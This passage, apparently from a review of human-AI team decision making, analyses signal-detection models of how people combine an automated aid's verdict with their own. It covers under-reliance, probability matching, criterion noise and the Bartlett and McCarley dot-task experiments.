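Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a much broader result. They argue that no rule for combining a person's answer with an AI's, using the confidence of each, can beat the better member once the correlation between their errors reaches a threshold. For two equally accurate members, they say, this threshold is roughly their accuracy. If so, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.80, could gain nothing from combining their opinions.

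Shared errors limit what a team can gain, as follows from the formula for correlated evidence above. However, the specific theorems fail some simple checks.

For two equally sensitive members, the formula for correlated evidence reduces to d′² = 2d²/(1 + r), where d is the sensitivity of each. This is greater than d² for every correlation below 1, so equally good partners can gain something at any such correlation if their evidence is jointly normal. The two radiologists would gain only around a quarter of a percentage point, but the paper claims that any gain is impossible.

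At 80% accuracy, the formula for the threshold gives 3.2, which would never rule out a gain because no correlation can exceed 1. The text instead gives 0.8, using an approximation that the paper derives for members who are barely better than chance. The text also states that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but under that approximation the threshold rises towards 1 as accuracy does.

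The formula for the best team's accuracy can be checked against the dot task, since Guo and colleagues start from the same equal-width normal curves. For a person with a sensitivity of 2, an aid with a sensitivity of 3 and independent errors, the formula gives 0.995, but the true maximum is 0.964. It also implies that a partner who flips a coin on every trial could halve the aid's errors, although a coin flip carries no information about the image. Another theorem sets a minimum gain based on the difference between the two members' sensitivities. For the dot-task pair, this minimum is about 20 percentage points, but the aid is wrong on fewer than 7% of trials, so a gain that large would put the team's accuracy above 100%. The paper leaves its full derivations to an extended version, which might repair some of these results, but the formulas as printed are unreliable.

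As evidence, the paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on ImageNet-16H, a set of images that people and AI models sorted into 16 categories. Teams below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the analysis includes 4,000 pairs of a person and a model, and the 145 people and 20 models it lists can form only 2,900. It is also unclear how formulas that overshoot so badly in simple cases could have predicted team accuracy to within about two points.

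Even if the numbers are right, they describe rules for combining answers, whereas a shortfall arises when people decide for themselves what to do with advice. Guo and colleagues suggest that most teams in the 2024 review failed to beat their better member because the members' errors were too strongly correlated. This may partly explain the results for radiologists and image classifiers, but it cannot explain those for the dot task. The aid in that task erred at random, whatever the image looked like, so participants could have achieved nearly all of the possible gain, but they still fell short.

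## Following the aid too little

The simplest explanation for the dot-task shortfall is that people moved towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. Researchers can measure this with Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model, which specifies how far an ideal person would move.

### Two cutoffs instead of one

In the model, the aid answers first. The person then sees the image as well as they would alone, but their cutoff for how orange it must look to be called "orange" depends on the aid's answer. The cutoff is low if the aid says "orange", so the person agrees even when the image looks slightly blue. It is high if the aid says "blue", so the person disagrees only when the image looks very orange.

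The best position for each cutoff is easiest to state as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely the evidence at the cutoff is on a signal trial than on a noise trial. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the ideal value after a given verdict is

β = [1 − P(signal | verdict)] / P(signal | verdict)

When signals appear on half the trials, the dot-task aid's "orange" is right 93.3% of the time, so β is 0.067/0.933, or about 0.072. The person should accept "orange" unless the image itself looks at least 14 times as likely to be blue as orange. After "blue", β is about 14.

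To convert β into the cutoff c, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* divides its natural logarithm by the person's own sensitivity:

c = ln β / d′

For a person with a d′ of 2, this gives cutoffs of −2.64/2 = −1.32 after "orange" and +1.32 after "blue". The formula given earlier for a team with two cutoffs then puts the hit rate at 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949, and the team reaches its ceiling for binary advice, a d′ of about 3.27. (The accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley misprints the matching formula for false alarms: it weights the trials on which the aid answers "noise" by one minus the person's false alarm rate instead of the aid's.)

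Meyer and Kuchar point out that the ideal difference in ln β between the two verdicts depends only on how informative the aid is, not on the person's sensitivity (d′) or how serious each kind of error is. But converting ln β to c means dividing by d′, so people with lower sensitivity have to move their cutoffs further. With the same aid, a person with a d′ of 1 needs cutoffs of ±2.64, while a person with a d′ of 3 needs only ±0.88.

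Rarer signals move both cutoffs without changing the distance between them. If one image in ten is orange, a person with a d′ of 2 should use a cutoff of 1.10 when working alone, −0.22 after the aid answers "orange" and 2.42 after it answers "blue". The person should now lean only slightly towards "orange" when the aid answers "orange", because about four in ten of those answers are false alarms.

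How far a person should shift their cutoff in response to the aid also depends on the aid's own cutoff. If the aid leans towards raising alerts, its silence is more informative than an alert. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, and the aid's cutoff is −0.3, which leans slightly towards alerts. The person should lower their ln β by 0.63 after an alert and raise it by 1.01 after silence.

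### How much reliance is enough

A person with a d′ of 2 who moves the cutoffs only to ±0.57 reaches a team d′ of about 2.86, below the aid's 3. At about ±0.70, the team just matches the aid. So someone who moves the cutoffs in the right direction, but only a little more than half as far as they should, does no better than if they had copied the aid without looking at the images.

Suppose the person moves half the ideal distance, to ±0.66. In 1,000 trials they overrule the aid about 88 times, correcting 42 of its errors and introducing 45 new ones. The ideal user corrects about 25 errors and introduces 10. A person who follows the aid too little therefore catches more of its mistakes than an ideal user does. If they remember mainly the mistakes they caught, they could easily conclude that they should overrule it more often.

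Meyer and Kuchar drew a general curve of this kind. Its horizontal axis is the person's actual difference in ln β between the two verdicts, divided by the ideal difference. A value of 1 is ideal reliance, lower values are too little, and higher values are too much. The following table gives some calculated points on the curve for a person with a d′ of 2, with a better aid and with a worse one. Both aids are unbiased, and their evidence is independent of the person's.

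| Actual shift ÷ ideal shift | Team d′, aid at 3 | Team d′, aid at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.54 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.76 |
| Always copies the aid | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With the better aid, relying on it too little lowers the team's score towards the person's own. Relying on it too much lowers the score no further than the aid's, because a person who moves the cutoffs too far overrules the aid only when their own evidence is extremely strong, and they are then usually right.

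With the worse aid, relying on it too much does more harm than relying on it too little. Too little reliance barely hurts performance because the aid could only help slightly, but someone who shifts their response criterion more than about twice the optimal distance does worse than they would alone.

So in this model, over-reliance can't explain why a team scores below its aid. People may still have good reason to worry about over-reliance on a superior aid, for instance if its errors do more harm than a person's.

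### The evidence for undersized shifts

Even without an aid, people shift their cutoffs too little when signals become rarer or one kind of error becomes more serious. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from early laboratory studies, industrial inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection.

They also review experiments in which people had an aid. In one, published by Ingleby in 1974, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely to have occurred. They adjusted their criteria to the cue, but clearly by less than they should have. The exception was when the cue was highly valid. People then seemed to pay less attention to the sound and more to the cue, although the sound was still more detectable than the cue.

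In Murrell's 1977 experiment, people looked for a longer line among 16. They responded too weakly to the cue, and benefited from it only when it indicated which group of lines to look at. In two studies from 2001, one by Maltz and Meyer and the other by Meyer, people ran a simulated production process with a red or green warning light. They gave more weight to a more diagnostic light, though generally less than they should have, and they kept responding to lights that carried no information. In 2013, Botzer, Meyer and Parmet varied the contrast of faulty items to make them harder or easier to pick out. This did not affect how strongly people responded to the cues, and they again responded too weakly.

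Meyer and Kuchar conclude from these results that people relied too little on every aid of more than minimal quality, and so scored lower than a fully automatic system would have. Their claim that people relied too little is well supported, apart from Ingleby's exception. But the lower score does not follow for every aid, because shifting too little makes a person score lower than the aid alone only if the aid is clearly better than the person. In the table above, a person who makes half the ideal shift with the worse aid scores more than twice the aid's d′.

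*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of different quality. Douer and Meyer measured each person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the person's answers that remained once the system's verdict was known. An ideal user of a superior system contributes little, because the verdict nearly settles the answer. The measured contributions were close to the ideal ones, with one systematic exception: people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. This result does not show that people underuse aids everywhere, but under-reliance does the most damage when the aid is much better than the person.

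The dot experiments provide the most direct measurement. Bartlett and McCarley calculated c separately for trials on which the aid indicated "orange" and trials on which it indicated "blue". The last two columns of this table combine the differences they reported.

| Experiment | Observed gap between cutoffs | Ideal gap | Observed ÷ ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aid displays its evidence) | 1.26 | 2.66 | 0.47 |
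| 2 (verdict only) | 1.33 | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 (as 1, with points for accuracy) | 1.27 | 2.82 | 0.45 |

People adjusted to the aid's advice about half as much as they should have. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy and people received feedback after every trial, so ignorance of its accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason.

Half the ideal shift is slightly less than a typical participant needs to match the aid, so the model correctly predicts a shortfall, but only a very small one. For a person with a d′ of 2, the observed cutoffs give a predicted team d′ of 2.92 to 2.96, which is 0.04 to 0.08 below the aid's. The actual gap between the team and its better member averaged 0.29.

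Averaging may explain part of the difference. Suppose half of the participants had ignored the aid and the other half had used it perfectly. The average cutoffs would have been ±0.66, about what the experiments found, but the average team d′ would have been only 2.63. Relying too little loses more than relying a bit more gains, so variation in reliance lowers the average. The same is true when one person relies on the aid more on some trials than on others.

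A measured gap between the two cutoffs does not show that people keep two cutoffs. Bartlett and McCarley note that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce such a gap, including deferring to the aid outright on some trials and ignoring it on the rest. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, Tikhomirov and colleagues found that a mixture of cutoff shifts and outright deference fitted people's answers better than cutoff shifts that were too small alone.

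Another limitation is that once the cutoffs are allowed to be wrong by any amount, the model no longer predicts how well a team will do. Researchers have to measure the cutoffs first. The assumption that people see equally well after either verdict is also open to doubt. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's sensitivity may have differed depending on whether there was an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully after one. (In that experiment, incidentally, the team did better than either the person or the alerting system alone.)

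### Better aids

If people shift their cutoffs too little, the problem should be easier to see with a better aid, because the ideal shift is larger. For a person with a d′ of 2, the ideal cutoffs are ±0.20 when the aid is right 60% of the time, ±0.87 when it is right 85% of the time and ±1.59 when it is right 96% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley used these three levels of reliability in their later experiment, with the same dot task. The next table gives the model's predicted proportion correct for people who always make half the ideal shift and for people who always use cutoffs of ±0.50, whatever the aid's reliability.

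| Aid's accuracy | Best team | Half the ideal shift | Cutoffs fixed at ±0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.837 |
| 0.85 | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| 0.96 | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.924 |

Making half the ideal shift lowers the team's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point with the 60% aid. With the 96% aid, it lowers accuracy by nearly two points and leaves the team less accurate than the aid alone. The fixed cutoffs are slightly too far apart for the worst aid, where the person would be a little more accurate alone (0.841), and much too close together for the best one. Someone who uses the same cutoffs with every aid can therefore appear to misuse a poor aid and disuse a good one.

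Efficiency in the experiment followed a similar pattern. It was close to ideal with the 60% aid and became very poor as the aid improved, which Bartlett and McCarley call ironic. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett's doctoral thesis (2018), explains that efficiency was high with the poorest aid because the best strategy approaches ignoring an aid as it becomes useless. People who give every aid too little weight therefore come close to the best strategy when the aid is poor, even if they have no skill at judging aids.

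These efficiency results compare teams with the optimum, not with the aid alone. If the participants were about as good at the task as those in the earlier dot experiments, who were right about 84% of the time alone, teams with the 60% aid must have scored far above it. A person of that ability beats the 85% aid even when making only half the ideal shift. The 96% aid is the only one accurate enough for half the ideal shift to leave the team worse than the aid alone. Matching it takes about two thirds of the ideal shift, and matching an aid with a d′ of 4, which is right nearly 98% of the time, takes three quarters.

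*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment. It assigned 127 participants to aids of different reliability and to an easier or harder detection task, and compared their aided performance with an optimal strategy. Performance was always below the optimum, and furthest below it with the most reliable aid. The loss of accuracy was substantial. Because this experiment also compared performance with the optimum, it does not establish that teams did worse than the aid alone.

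### Harder tasks

*Leaving money on the table* also found that people fell furthest short when the task was hardest. This tells us more about people's behavior than the reliability result does, because the model does not guarantee it. For example, two people might use the dot-task aid, one with a d′ of 2 and the other, who finds the task harder, with a d′ of 1. If each makes half of their own ideal shift, each team's accuracy is just under two percentage points below its best possible level. If both instead use cutoffs of ±0.66, the first team still falls about two points short, but the second falls nearly nine points short and is right 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the aid alone.

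So a loss that grows strongly with difficulty suggests that people don't increase their reliance on the aid enough when their own evidence gets worse. *Leaving money on the table* draws essentially this conclusion, and lists failing to depend more on the aid when it is better or the task is harder as one mechanism of disuse. This calculation is only a guide, since the size of the effect depends on how hard the two tasks were.

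Something similar happens without an aid. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* tested how people shift their cutoff when one answer is more likely to be correct, at seven levels of image contrast. Their cutoffs were further from the ideal at lower contrast, and equally so in both groups of participants. This suggests that distrust of machines isn't needed to explain the pattern. But the result doesn't show whether people fail to adjust at all. The ideal shift grows as the evidence weakens, so even someone who always made half of it would be further from the ideal at low contrast.

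A study of response times seems to contradict the result on difficulty. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to classify shapes as more like a circle or more like an ellipse. An on-screen avatar suggested an answer, and was right either 82% of the time or 50%, which is chance level with two categories. Each of the two experiments had 36 participants. In the first, participants used each aid in a separate session, and in the second, aided and unaided trials came in random order.

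Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency with a "capacity coefficient", which compares how quickly a person answers with and without the aid:

C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

Here F(t) is the share of responses made by time t, not a false alarm rate. If a person answers 50% of unaided trials and 60% of aided trials within 600 milliseconds, C is ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 1.36. C is above 1 when the aid speeds the person up and below 1 when it slows them down.

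In the first experiment, the coefficient was generally indistinguishable from 1, except that wrong advice slowed people down on the easy shapes. Aided decisions were more efficient on the hard shapes than on the easy ones. The second experiment found no such difference in efficiency, although the 82% aid made people more accurate on the hard shapes.

This does not conflict with *Leaving money on the table*, because the comparison is with the same person working alone. When a task gets harder, a person can gain more from a good aid while also leaving more of its potential unused. In the earlier calculation, the person with a d′ of 1 and cutoffs of ±0.66 gains about 16 percentage points over working alone but is still nearly nine points below the best possible team. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the teams with the aid alone or with an optimal d′, so we can't tell from their efficiency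 results whether the teams fell short of either.

The first experiment is also a poor guide to how much people rely on aids in general. Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who were right less than half the time on the hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, reasoning that they were not actively engaged in the task. But someone who always copied that aid would have been right 82% of the time overall and wrong on all of those trials. The rule therefore removes the people who followed the aid most closely, whether they were inattentive or had decided that the aid was more accurate than they were.

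## Overruling the aid without knowing when it is wrong

A person can overrule the aid as often as an ideal user would and still do worse than the aid alone if most of the verdicts they overrule are correct. In 1,000 trials with the dot-task aid, the ideal user overrules about 35 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 10. Reversing 35 verdicts at random would correct two or three errors and introduce more than 30.

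### Settling disagreements at random

Suppose the person makes up their own mind on every trial, then gives either the aid's answer or their own. Let q be the share of trials on which they give the aid's. If the choice has nothing to do with who is right, the aid is as accurate on the trials where they use its answer as it is overall, and the same goes for the person on the remaining trials. So

PC(team) = q·PC(aid) + (1 − q)·PC(person)

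A weighted average of two different numbers is below the larger one unless the larger one gets all the weight. So if the aid performs better than the human, the team performs worse than the aid whenever q is below 1, no matter how much the human's and the aid's errors overlap.

The choice between following and overruling the aid only matters when the person and the aid disagree, and the aid is more likely to be wrong on those trials. If errors are independent, the dot-task aid is wrong on about 7% of all trials but on about 27% of those where the person disagrees with it. Because the aid is still right in about 73% of disagreements, a person who overrules it in a random selection of them loses, on average, between two and three right answers for every error they correct.

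Bartlett and McCarley describe three simple rules that a team might follow. Under the coin-flip rule, which comes from research on pairs of people, the team gives the shared answer when the members agree and flips a coin when they don't. Hit and false alarm rates average in the same way as PC, so for the dot-task pair

H = ½(0.82 + 0.933) = 0.877

F = ½(0.14 + 0.067) = 0.104

This gives a d′ of about 2.4, against 3.0 for the aid.

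Under probability matching, the person defers to the aid at a rate equal to its reliability, here 93.3% of the time. People often do this in gambling experiments. If one option pays off 70% of the time, they choose it on about 70% of trials, although they would win more by choosing it every time. Bartlett and McCarley cite studies in which people also matched their responses to an alarm's reliability when they couldn't see the raw data. For the dot-task pair, probability matching gives a hit rate of 0.925 and a false alarm rate of 0.072, for a d′ of about 2.9.

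The "best decides" rule always follows whichever of the two, person or aid, is more accurate overall. The person has to know which one that is, but never has to judge whether the aid is wrong on a particular trial. In the dot task, the aid is more accurate, so the rule means always copying it.

The next table compares these rules with two users who shift their cutoffs. The counts are per 1,000 trials, rounded, and assume independent errors.

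| How the person uses the aid | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | PC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.933 | 3.00 |
| Probability matching | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0.927 | 2.90 |
| Coin flip | 102 | 28 | 74 | 0.887 | 2.42 |
| Half the ideal cutoff shift | 88 | 42 | 45 | 0.930 | 2.95 |
| Ideal cutoff shift | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0.949 | 3.27 |

The person who makes half the ideal shift overrules the aid nearly as often as the coin-flipper but loses far less accuracy, because they overrule it only when the image looks fairly clear to them. Probability matching introduces about as many new errors as ideal use but corrects only about a sixth as many of the aid's errors.

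### Telling good advice from bad

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reached a more pessimistic result. (The paper dates from the late 1980s, and 2013 is the year of its online version.) In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. When they reject it, they have to solve the problem in whatever time is left, which lowers their accuracy to 40%. If they are as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice, then

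P(correct) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The team does worse than both the aid alone and the person alone. It does worse than the person only because of the lost time. If the person were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, the team would score 0.65, the average of the aid's and the person's scores. The 40% figure is hypothetical.

One could object that people accept good advice more often than bad. Lehner and colleagues reply that we shouldn't presume so, because it would mean that the weaker problem solver could outdo the stronger one before even working on the problem. Their reply is fair for someone who judges the advice without examining the case, but it has less force in the dot task, where the person looks at the image and so has evidence that the aid lacks.

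Lehner and colleagues then suppose that the person accepts 70% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice:

P(correct) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.66

The first term covers right advice that the person accepts. The second covers right advice that they reject before finding the answer themselves, and the third covers wrong advice that they reject and replace with the right answer. About two of the eleven points gained come from accepting advice more often overall (58% of the time instead of 50%), and the rest come from distinguishing right advice from wrong. The person now does better than they would alone but still worse than the aid, again because of the lost time. With 60% accuracy after a rejection, the team would score 0.74 and beat the aid.

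Another example gives the same score of 0.74, but here the person judges their own chances of being right instead of judging the advice. The person keeps 70% of the problems they would get right and hands over 70% of those they would get wrong, without losing any time. The scores match because the person and the aid are interchangeable in the algebra. In principle, then, it is as useful for people to know when they are likely to be wrong as to know when the aid is.

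How well a person must know when their own answers are right or wrong depends on the aid. In this example, they would have to sort more than about 61% of their own right and wrong answers correctly for the team to beat the aid. For the dot-task pair, the figure is about 73%.

Overlapping knowledge makes it harder for a person to improve on the aid. Lehner and colleagues consider an aid that solves every problem the person can solve and some others as well. With no time penalty in either calculation, this overlap lowers the team's score from 0.74 to 0.67. They report a smaller drop, from 0.68 to 0.67, but their earlier result was 0.66, not 0.68, and it included a time penalty that the new calculation leaves out. However well the person judged when to overrule the aid, this team could not outscore it, because the person is wrong whenever the aid is wrong.

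### When an override helps

The general condition for beating the aid follows from counting what overrides do:

PC(team) = PC(aid) + P(override turns a wrong answer right) − P(override turns a right answer wrong)

The team beats the aid only if the person's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In a yes-or-no task, overruling the aid means giving the opposite answer, so an override is right whenever the aid is wrong. More than half of the overrides must therefore occur when the aid is wrong. In a task with more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy.

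How demanding this is depends on the aid. Let w be the share of the aid's wrong verdicts that the person overrules, and r the share of its right verdicts. The team beats the aid if

w / r > PC(aid) / [1 − PC(aid)]

For an aid that is right 70% of the time, the ratio on the right is 2.33. A person who overrules 70% of the aid's wrong verdicts and 30% of its right ones has the same ratio, so Lehner and colleagues' discerning user would score 0.70 in a yes-or-no task, the same as the aid.

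To do as well as the dot-task aid alone, a person using it must be about 14 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. A person with a d′ of 2 who overrules the aid whenever they disagree is only about 5 times as likely. If they shift their cutoff half as far as is ideal, the ratio rises to about 13, just short of what they need, and with the full ideal shift it rises to about 37. Matching an aid with a d′ of 4 takes a ratio of 43.

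### Why confidence is not enough

Letting whichever member is more confident decide is not, in general, a safe way to meet this condition, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each member gives a calibrated probability, so that when it puts the chance of a signal at 90%, a signal is present 90% of the time. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no, and they call it reliable if, in every situation, it is at least as accurate as the *worse* member. They prove that every reliable strategy always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

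Here is a small example of how the more confident member can mislead a team:

| Number of cases | Person | Aid | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% sure of signal | 90% sure of signal | 9 signals |
| 1 | 90% sure of signal | 60% sure of noise | noise |
| 1 | 60% sure of noise | 90% sure of signal | noise |
| 4 | 60% sure of noise | 60% sure of noise | 2 noise, 2 signals |

Both members are calibrated. Each is 90% sure on ten cases and right on nine of them, and 60% sure on five cases and right on three. Each gets 12 of the 15 right. A team that follows the more confident member gets only 11, because that member is wrong both times they disagree. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 11. Someone who had learned that the correct answer in this setting is "noise" when the members disagree would get 13.

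So a person's 90% confidence may match their accuracy across all their cases but be far off in the cases where the aid disagrees. Certainty is the exception, because if a calibrated person is 100% sure, no information from the aid would change the answer. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one team member decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

Even when the participant's and the aid's errors are independent, high confidence doesn't always justify overruling the aid. Suppose a participant in the dot task is 95% sure that an image is blue, but the aid labels it orange. The image gives odds of 19 to 1 for blue and the aid's label gives odds of 14 to 1 for orange, so the chance that the image is blue is only about 58%. Overruling the aid is therefore only slightly better than deferring to it, and a participant who was 90% sure should have deferred.

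The theorem describes the worst case, not what usually happens, and it covers only deterministic rules. Choosing between the members by coin flip is reliable in Peng and colleagues' sense but can't beat the better member, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two members' accuracies.

Peng and colleagues show that combining predictions can work if the team members' predictions are independent, or if someone has learned from data how those predictions jointly relate to the truth. The dot task met the first condition, so the theorem does little to explain the shortfall there. It matters more when a radiologist and a classifier read the same scans, because combining their predictions would require records of how their past disagreements turned out.

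### Cutoffs that vary from trial to trial

A person can also add noise by varying their cutoffs between trials, even if they never choose at random whom to follow. The contingent criterion model assumes that each cutoff stays fixed. Suppose instead that someone with a d′ of 2, working alone, uses a strict cutoff of 1 on a random half of the trials and a lenient cutoff of −1 on the other half. Their overall hit rate is 0.74 and their false alarm rate is 0.26, so their measured c is 0 and their measured d′ is only 1.3. Pooling the trials makes them look unbiased and less sensitive, although their d′ is still 2 at each cutoff.

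More realistically, the cutoff might vary around its average c with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of s, independently of the evidence. The person answers "signal" when the evidence X exceeds c + e, where e is the error in the cutoff on that trial. That is the same as X − e exceeding c. The standard deviation of X − e is √(1 + s²) instead of 1, so

H = Φ[(d′/2 − c) / √(1 + s²)]

F = Φ[(−d′/2 − c) / √(1 + s²)]

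The measured d′ and the measured c are both smaller than the true values by a factor of √(1 + s²).

If s is 1, the factor is 1.41. A person with a d′ of 2 whose cutoffs after the dot-task aid's two verdicts average out to the ideal ±1.32 will then answer like someone with a d′ of 1.41 and cutoffs of ±0.93. With these values, the formula for a team with two cutoffs gives a hit rate of 0.914 and a false alarm rate of 0.086. The team's d′ is therefore about 2.7, below the aid's 3.0, even though the person gives the aid the right weight on average.

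There is good reason to expect some noise of this kind. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) argue in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise* that keeping a cutoff in mind is a memory task, so people will forget or distort it. They estimated the noise in an experiment on recognizing groups of words and concluded that it was "not trivial in magnitude".

Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, treat the noise as a slow drift, in which the cutoff x on each trial depends partly on where it was on the trial before:

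x(t) = b + a·x(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here b sets the average level and ε is a new random error on each trial, with variance σ². If a is 0, the cutoff varies independently from trial to trial, and if a is close to 1, it drifts slowly. When Vloeberghs and colleagues fitted the model to existing data from 20 people with 2,790 trials each, a ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 and σ² from 0.05 to 0.35. Mid-range values such as 0.9 and 0.15 would correspond to an s of very roughly 0.5, which is enough noise to lower measured d′ by about a tenth.

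Noise in a person's cutoff can explain why a team falls short of its ceiling only if the cutoff varies more when the person uses the aid. The ceiling is based on the person's measured d′ without the aid, which already includes the effect of any noise present when they work alone. Greater variation with the aid is plausible, since the person has to keep track of two cutoffs and switch between them.

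### Noise or undersized shifts?

In averaged data, this extra noise looks much like following the aid too little. When s is 1, an ideal gap of 2.64 between the two cutoffs is measured as 1.87, so a researcher would conclude that the person had moved their cutoff only 71% as far as is ideal.

Noise alone doesn't fit the dot experiments, however. Participants' measured gap was about half the ideal one. Noise could halve the gap only if s were about 1.7, but the team's d′ would then be about 2.05, well below the roughly 2.7 that teams achieved. Undersized shifts alone predict a d′ of about 2.9, which is slightly too high. Combining the two fits better, since average shifts of 57% of the ideal and an s of 0.6 give a measured gap of 1.29 and a team d′ of 2.7. This doesn't prove that participants' cutoffs were noisy, because differences in reliance between participants could also lower the average.

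Researchers could start by calculating d′ separately for each of the aid's two verdicts. If the person's cutoffs are fixed but too close together, both values should equal the person's d′ when working alone. If the cutoffs vary more when the person has the aid, both values should be lower. Lower values would still be ambiguous, since looking less carefully when using an aid would also reduce d′.

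A more direct method is to present every trial twice. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* describes this "double-pass" design, in which researchers record how often people are right and how often they give the same answer both times. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that if the stimulus is identical, any inconsistency must come from inside the observer.

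An aided version would have to show the same image and the same verdict from the aid on each pass. If people saw each image the same way both times, someone who settled disagreements with the aid by coin flip would still contradict themselves on about 10% of dot-task trials, while someone with fixed cutoffs never would. Real perception varies, so researchers would need to measure how consistent each person is without the aid, then calculate how consistent they would be with it if their cutoffs were fixed.

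The double-pass method can't distinguish a person whose cutoff drifts from one who sometimes just defers to the aid. Bartlett and McCarley suggest varying the strength of the signal to separate the two. A person who uses cutoffs should overrule the aid more often when the image strongly contradicts it, while a person who defers at random should be equally likely to stick to their own answer whether or not they are confident.

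Slow drift in the cutoff would also show up in the order of the answers, since people would tend to repeat the same answer for a while. Vloeberghs and colleagues recovered the simulated path of a drifting cutoff fairly well from 500 trials per person, but participants in the dot experiments did only 100 aided trials each.

Benjamin and colleagues and Vloeberghs and colleagues estimated cutoff noise in people working without an aid, so their estimates don't show whether using one makes the noise worse. The closest evidence from aided decisions comes from Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that people seemed to switch at random between shifting their cutoff and deferring outright. This randomness differs from cutoff noise and isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who alternated between using ideal cutoffs and copying the dot-task aid would be right between 93.3% and 94.9% of the time, and so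 would never do worse than the aid.

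## Experiments on how people combine the aid's verdict with their own

Someone who shifts their cutoff too little can get the same score as someone who defers to the aid at random, but the two overrule the aid at different rates and on different trials. Bartlett and McCarley looked for such differences in their dot experiments. They calculated how each participant would have performed under seven fixed rules for combining two opinions, then compared these predictions with what the participants did.

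### Three versions of the dot task

Bartlett and McCarley recruited 40, 37 and 36 people for three experiments at Flinders University in South Australia. Most were women, and the average age in each experiment was 21 or 22. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. A session lasted about 45 minutes and paid ten Australian dollars.

Each image was 256 by 256 pixels. In an orange image, every pixel had a 52% chance of being orange and a 48% chance of being blue, and in a blue image the chances were reversed. A computer that counted the pixels would practically never make a mistake, because the average numbers of orange pixels in the two kinds of image are about 20 standard deviations apart. The uncertainty in this task therefore comes almost entirely from human eyesight, and all the images are about equally hard.

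Participants practised for 50 trials alone and 50 with the aid, then completed two test blocks of 100 trials, one alone and one with the aid. Half did the aided block first. On aided trials, they saw the aid's answer for one second, then the image, which stayed on the screen until they responded. They then saw a message indicating whether they were right. On unaided trials, the words "Waiting for sample" replaced the aid's answer to keep the timing the same.

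The three experiments differed only in the advice and the scoring. In the first, the aid gave a colour and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", which showed how far the aid's reading was from its cutoff. The second left out the rating. The third brought it back and added a running score, with five points for each right answer and minus five for each wrong one.

The aid raised participants' d′ in all three experiments, by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. When Bartlett and McCarley pooled the experiments, the increase was 0.54 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67). The next table gives the d′ that each rule predicts minus the d′ that participants achieved, so a positive number means people did worse than the rule predicts.

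| Rule | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence shared, best weights | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| All evidence shared, equal weights | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Ideal cutoffs, binary advice | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.80) |
| "Signal" if either member answers "signal" | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.57) |
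| Best decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |

The strategies rank in the same order every time. People clearly outperformed only the coin-flip strategy, and their performance was closest to that of probability matching, in which a person defers to the aid on 93% of trials.

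### Why probability matching is the wrong explanation

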